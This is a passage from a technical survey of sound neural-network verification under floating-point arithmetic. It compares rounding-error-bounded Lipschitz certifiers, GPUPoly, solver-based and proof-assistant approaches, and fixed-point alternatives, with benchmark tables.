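
The factor α_k limits how much the layer can amplify the error it receives. It is very close to ‖W‖, the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can lengthen a vector. The term β_k is the layer's own rounding error. Apart from small terms for the bias and for underflow, it is about

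(n + 1) · u · ‖|W|‖ · r_{k−1}

where r_{k−1} limits the length of the activation vector entering the layer, and |W| is the matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are necessary because rounding errors don't cancel when the products do.

Suppose each layer has 128 inputs and no biases, ‖W‖ is 1, ‖|W|‖ is 5 and the input vector has length 10. Each layer adds at most 0.00038 of rounding error, so the bound after nine layers is about 0.0035. If ‖W‖ is 2 instead, the bounds on the inherited error and the activations both double at each layer, and the final error bound is 0.89. The method is therefore useful for deep networks only if their spectral norms are small.

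The error model also assumes that nothing overflows, and the verifier has to establish this for the whole region. In Murray's method, the overflow check for a layer uses the limit D from the layer before, and the new D then relies on that check. For each output, the verifier computes an upper limit S on the sum of the absolute products. If

S(1 + γ_n) + the largest bias + a tiny absolute term

is below 3.4 × 10^38, and so is every single product, the layer can't overflow. With finite weights and inputs, this also rules out NaNs.

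A proof about f also holds for the program if the margin it guarantees is larger than the error bound. This is the earlier condition b − v > E, with a proven bound in place of E.

### A certifier with a stricter test

The real-valued certifier that Murray refuted accepts an input x if its margin m(x) exceeds L · ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε the radius. Murray's new certifier requires

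m̂(x) − L · ε − E_centre − E_region > 0

where m̂(x) is the margin between the program's computed scores. The two error terms come from the last layer's version of the calculation above, and both are necessary because the argument has three steps:

1. The real margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_centre.
2. The real margin at any x′ within distance ε is lower by at most L · ε.
3. The program's margin at x′ is lower than the real one by at most E_region.

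Suppose m̂(x) is 0.5 and L · ε is 0.4. If each error term is 0.02, the input passes with 0.06 to spare. If each is 0.06, the input fails, even though the real-valued test would probably accept it.

Before deployment, an engineer can reduce the error terms by also running the network in float64. At x, the measured difference between the two runs, plus float64's own very small error bound, replaces the worst-case estimate of the error reaching the last layer. The engineer can't measure every other input in the region, but can add an allowance for the distance ε to the actual lengths of the activation vectors in the float64 run, which gives tighter limits r_k for the whole region. The result is still a proof, unlike a comparison of float32 and float64 scores on test data.

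Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray used AI tools to develop both. Rocq checks every proof regardless of who wrote it, so trusting the theorems requires little beyond trusting their definitions and ten standard assumptions about spectral norms. On three models, the Python code's outputs exactly match those of the earlier, formally verified certifier, but this comparison tests only the part of the code that assumes real arithmetic.

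Murray tested the certifier on six fully connected ReLU networks. The table shows the percentage of the test set that each method certified. HIGGS is a particle physics task, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

| Network | Real arithmetic assumed | With error bound | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
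| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the room that the certificate leaves for rounding error depends on the radius ε. CIFAR-10's input vectors are about 207 times as long as its radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. On average, the error terms took up slightly more of CIFAR-10's margin than L · ε did. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only about one percentage point.

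The loss also grows with layer width. When Murray widened the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, though with the float64 measurements it was at most 1.4.

Certifying each input takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of the spectral norms that takes from a few seconds to about three minutes. The earlier certifier computed these norms with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for CIFAR-10. The new one computes them in float64 and tracks its rounding error so that it never underestimates a norm. It takes under 20 seconds to compute the norms for CIFAR-10.

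The guarantee as written covers additions in any order, but the Rocq proof covers only left-to-right addition. The theory applies to float16, float32 and float64, but the certifier accepted no inputs in float16. In float64, no input lost its certificate because of the rounding bound.

The theory requires activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU and absolute value, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. Sigmoid also breaks the assumption that the function returns 0 at 0. Murray expects that an activation function that rounds would add one more term to the bound. For tanh this term could be small, since a correctly rounded `tanhf` has a relative error of at most 2^−24 outside the subnormal range. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) accounts for rounding in the activation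 function, but only for one input at a time and assuming no overflow.

### Polyhedral analysis with outward rounding

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which handles sigmoid and tanh. DeepPoly gives each neuron an interval and two linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's neurons. To bound an output, it substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. DeepPoly and GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors, are part of ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports experiments on networks with up to about a million neurons.

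GPUPoly accounts for rounding in its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To allow for rounding in the network, it also widens every product by one ulp in each direction. Its developers state that its certificates hold for any order of additions and any rounding mode, at the precision the analysis uses. ERAN always runs GPUPoly in float64, so a user who verifies a float32 network through ERAN gets a certificate for a float64 program.

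The claim about order is doubtful because this kind of widening fails on the earlier example of 2^53 and nine ones. Murray accepts the developers' claim without testing it.

Murray altered ERAN's front end so that GPUPoly would run in float32. With this change, 90% of MNIST images were both certified and correctly classified, but at most 0.02% were on each of the other four image networks, because float32 rounding in the analysis itself loosened the bounds too much. For a fairer comparison, Murray ran the analysis in float64 and accounted for float32 rounding only in the network's multiplications. This favours GPUPoly, since it leaves out most of the rounding in the additions. The table shows how much of its real-arithmetic result each tool kept, counting only images both certified and correctly classified.

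| Network | Lipschitz certifier, with measurements | GPUPoly, generous version |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.4% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 99.5% | 70.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 98.3% | 1.3% |

Murray's certifier subtracts one error allowance from the final margin. GPUPoly widens every product in its analysis to allow for rounding error, and these allowances compound as it substitutes back through the layers. GPUPoly was also slower, taking 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

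All the networks in the comparison had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method. But GPUPoly had the easier task, since it had to certify only a box that fits inside Murray's round region. Over the reals, GPUPoly certified more of the correctly classified images on CIFAR-10 than Murray's certifier did (41% against 36%). Its losses on the other networks therefore don't show that it would do badly on a network trained differently.

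### Solvers and other interval methods

*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, APSEC, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, which also accounts for rounding in the network. It replaces the floating-point ReLU network with one that calculates with intervals of real numbers, wide enough to include the rounding errors, and then expresses the new network's robustness as a mixed-integer problem. The number formats and orders of addition it covers depend on how it computes those intervals. Intervals based on the dot-product bound above would cover every order, while intervals that follow one sequence of additions would cover only that sequence.

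The formulation is exact, but a solver that rounds can still give a wrong answer, as happened with MIPVerify on the backdoored networks. The method has been tried only on small problems. According to Murray, the experiments used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, address only the verifier's own rounding. Their solver, JET, treats each layer as a set of equations over the real numbers and keeps an interval for every variable, with outward rounding. It narrows the intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the negated postcondition. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the input region in two and repeats the process. The guarantee applies to f, not to an implementation with a particular floating-point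 format or order of operations. It would extend to a program only if the program performed the same operations in the same order and precision.

They ran JET and four other verifiers on nine of the SAT ReLU problems from VNN-COMP 2025, with a limit of five minutes each and without the attacks that many tools use to find counterexamples quickly. α,β-CROWN wrongly declared two unsafe networks safe on a CPU, and one of them on a GPU. PyRAT made the same two errors on a GPU, where the PyTorch library gives it no control over rounding. On a CPU, PyRAT rounds outwards and made no errors, but it solved only one problem.

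JET made no errors either, but this is weak evidence that it is sound. It solved two problems and found a counterexample in both, so it never declared a network safe. Tsao and Talbot attribute the other tools' errors to rounding, which is plausible but not established. In these networks, a counterexample has to meet its limits exactly, so a tool could also miss it because of a tolerance or a mishandled boundary case.

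Szász's group in Szeged has built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, to cover different orders of addition. In February 2026, Szász reported that the verifiers could bound the group's backdoors, which react to precision or to the order of a sum, and that the work was being prepared for publication. No published results yet show how many ordinary networks the verifiers can certify.

### Float32 networks in proof assistants

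*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) connects error bounds to bit-level arithmetic inside Lean, another program that checks proofs. TorchLean stores a network as a graph of operations and can interpret it over the reals, over intervals or in float32. One of its two float32 models defines each operation bit by bit, including NaN and infinity. The other rounds the exact real result, which is the form that error bounds need. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree for basic arithmetic as long as no NaN, infinity or overflow occurs.

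A theorem about either model applies to a real machine only if the machine behaves as the model does. TorchLean explicitly assumes this, and also assumes the order in which a GPU adds up a sum. The bit-level model is also very slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a training stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

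TorchLean's verification results are modest so far. On 30 MNIST problems, its best method inside Lean proved 6 safe, while an external program found bounds for 13. The check in Lean used the language's fast built-in floating-point numbers. Lean's proof checker can't verify how these numbers behave, so the 6 results aren't yet complete float32 proofs. Newer work may remove that obstacle. *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean and cites logical models of floating-point numbers in Lean 4.34.0.

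### Changing the arithmetic

An engineer can also avoid floating point. In a fixed-point network, each number is an integer k that stands for k × 2^−s, with s fixed in advance. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't matter and every correct machine returns the same result. Fixed-point numbers also have no NaN. A table of stored values can replace the exponential or tanh, so the result doesn't depend on a maths library.

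Overflow is still possible, and it occurs at much smaller numbers. The product of two signed 8-bit integers can be as large as 16,384. A 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 such products, enough for almost any layer, but a 16-bit total can overflow after two. In C, signed overflow is undefined behaviour. Some processors return the largest possible value when a total overflows, which makes the order of the additions matter again. With a limit of 32,767, for example, 30,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 gives 22,767 from left to right, but 30,000 if the subtraction is done first.

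The program must also scale each total back to a short format before the next layer, which introduces rounding error. This error is easy to bound because rounding to the nearest step changes a number by at most half a step, and each output is rounded only once, however many terms the sum has. But the steps are coarse in an 8-bit network, so the bound may take up most of the margin. A proof about the original network is then not enough, and the verifier has to model the integer arithmetic exactly.

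Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the exact behaviour of each fixed-point operation as a mixed-integer problem. Their method solved more problems than bit-vector SMT solvers on most benchmarks, which suggests that linear methods are more promising for quantized networks than Henzinger and colleagues had argued. Verification is still NP-complete for a fixed format, so large networks remain hard to verify even when their arithmetic is reproducible.

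### Error bounds compared with C-level checking

The largest network that Murray certified has about 4.2 million parameters. The smallest has 216,000, more than the largest in the benchmark of Manino and colleagues, where software verifiers solved few of the whole networks. The two methods also detect different faults:

| | Error bound added to a real-valued proof | Exact check of the C program |
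|---|---|---|
| Time | milliseconds per input in the fastest tool | often more than 15 minutes per property |
| Order of additions | can cover all orders at once | only the order in the source |
| Property with no room for rounding | can't prove it | can prove or refute it |
| Overflow and NaN | can rule them out, but gives no failing input | can find a failing input |
| Maths library | needs a proven error limit for each function | needs the library's code or a model of it |
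| Array errors and wrong loop limits | assumes there are none | can find them |

The third row matters even for very simple programs. The small network that computes |x₀ − x₁| never returns more than 1 when its inputs are between 0 and 1. A bit-level verifier can prove this, but an error bound can't, because it allows for a result slightly above 1. Likewise, an error bound can put a limit on any drop in SoftSign's output but can't show that a drop occurs.

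For a classifier with millions of parameters, an engineer can use a software verifier to check array accesses and loop limits, which rarely depend on the floating-point values, and an error-bounding certifier to check robustness. The engineer must still confirm that the C code computes the layers the certifier analysed. If a converter swapped two weights, the program could pass every memory check even though the certificate applied to a different network.
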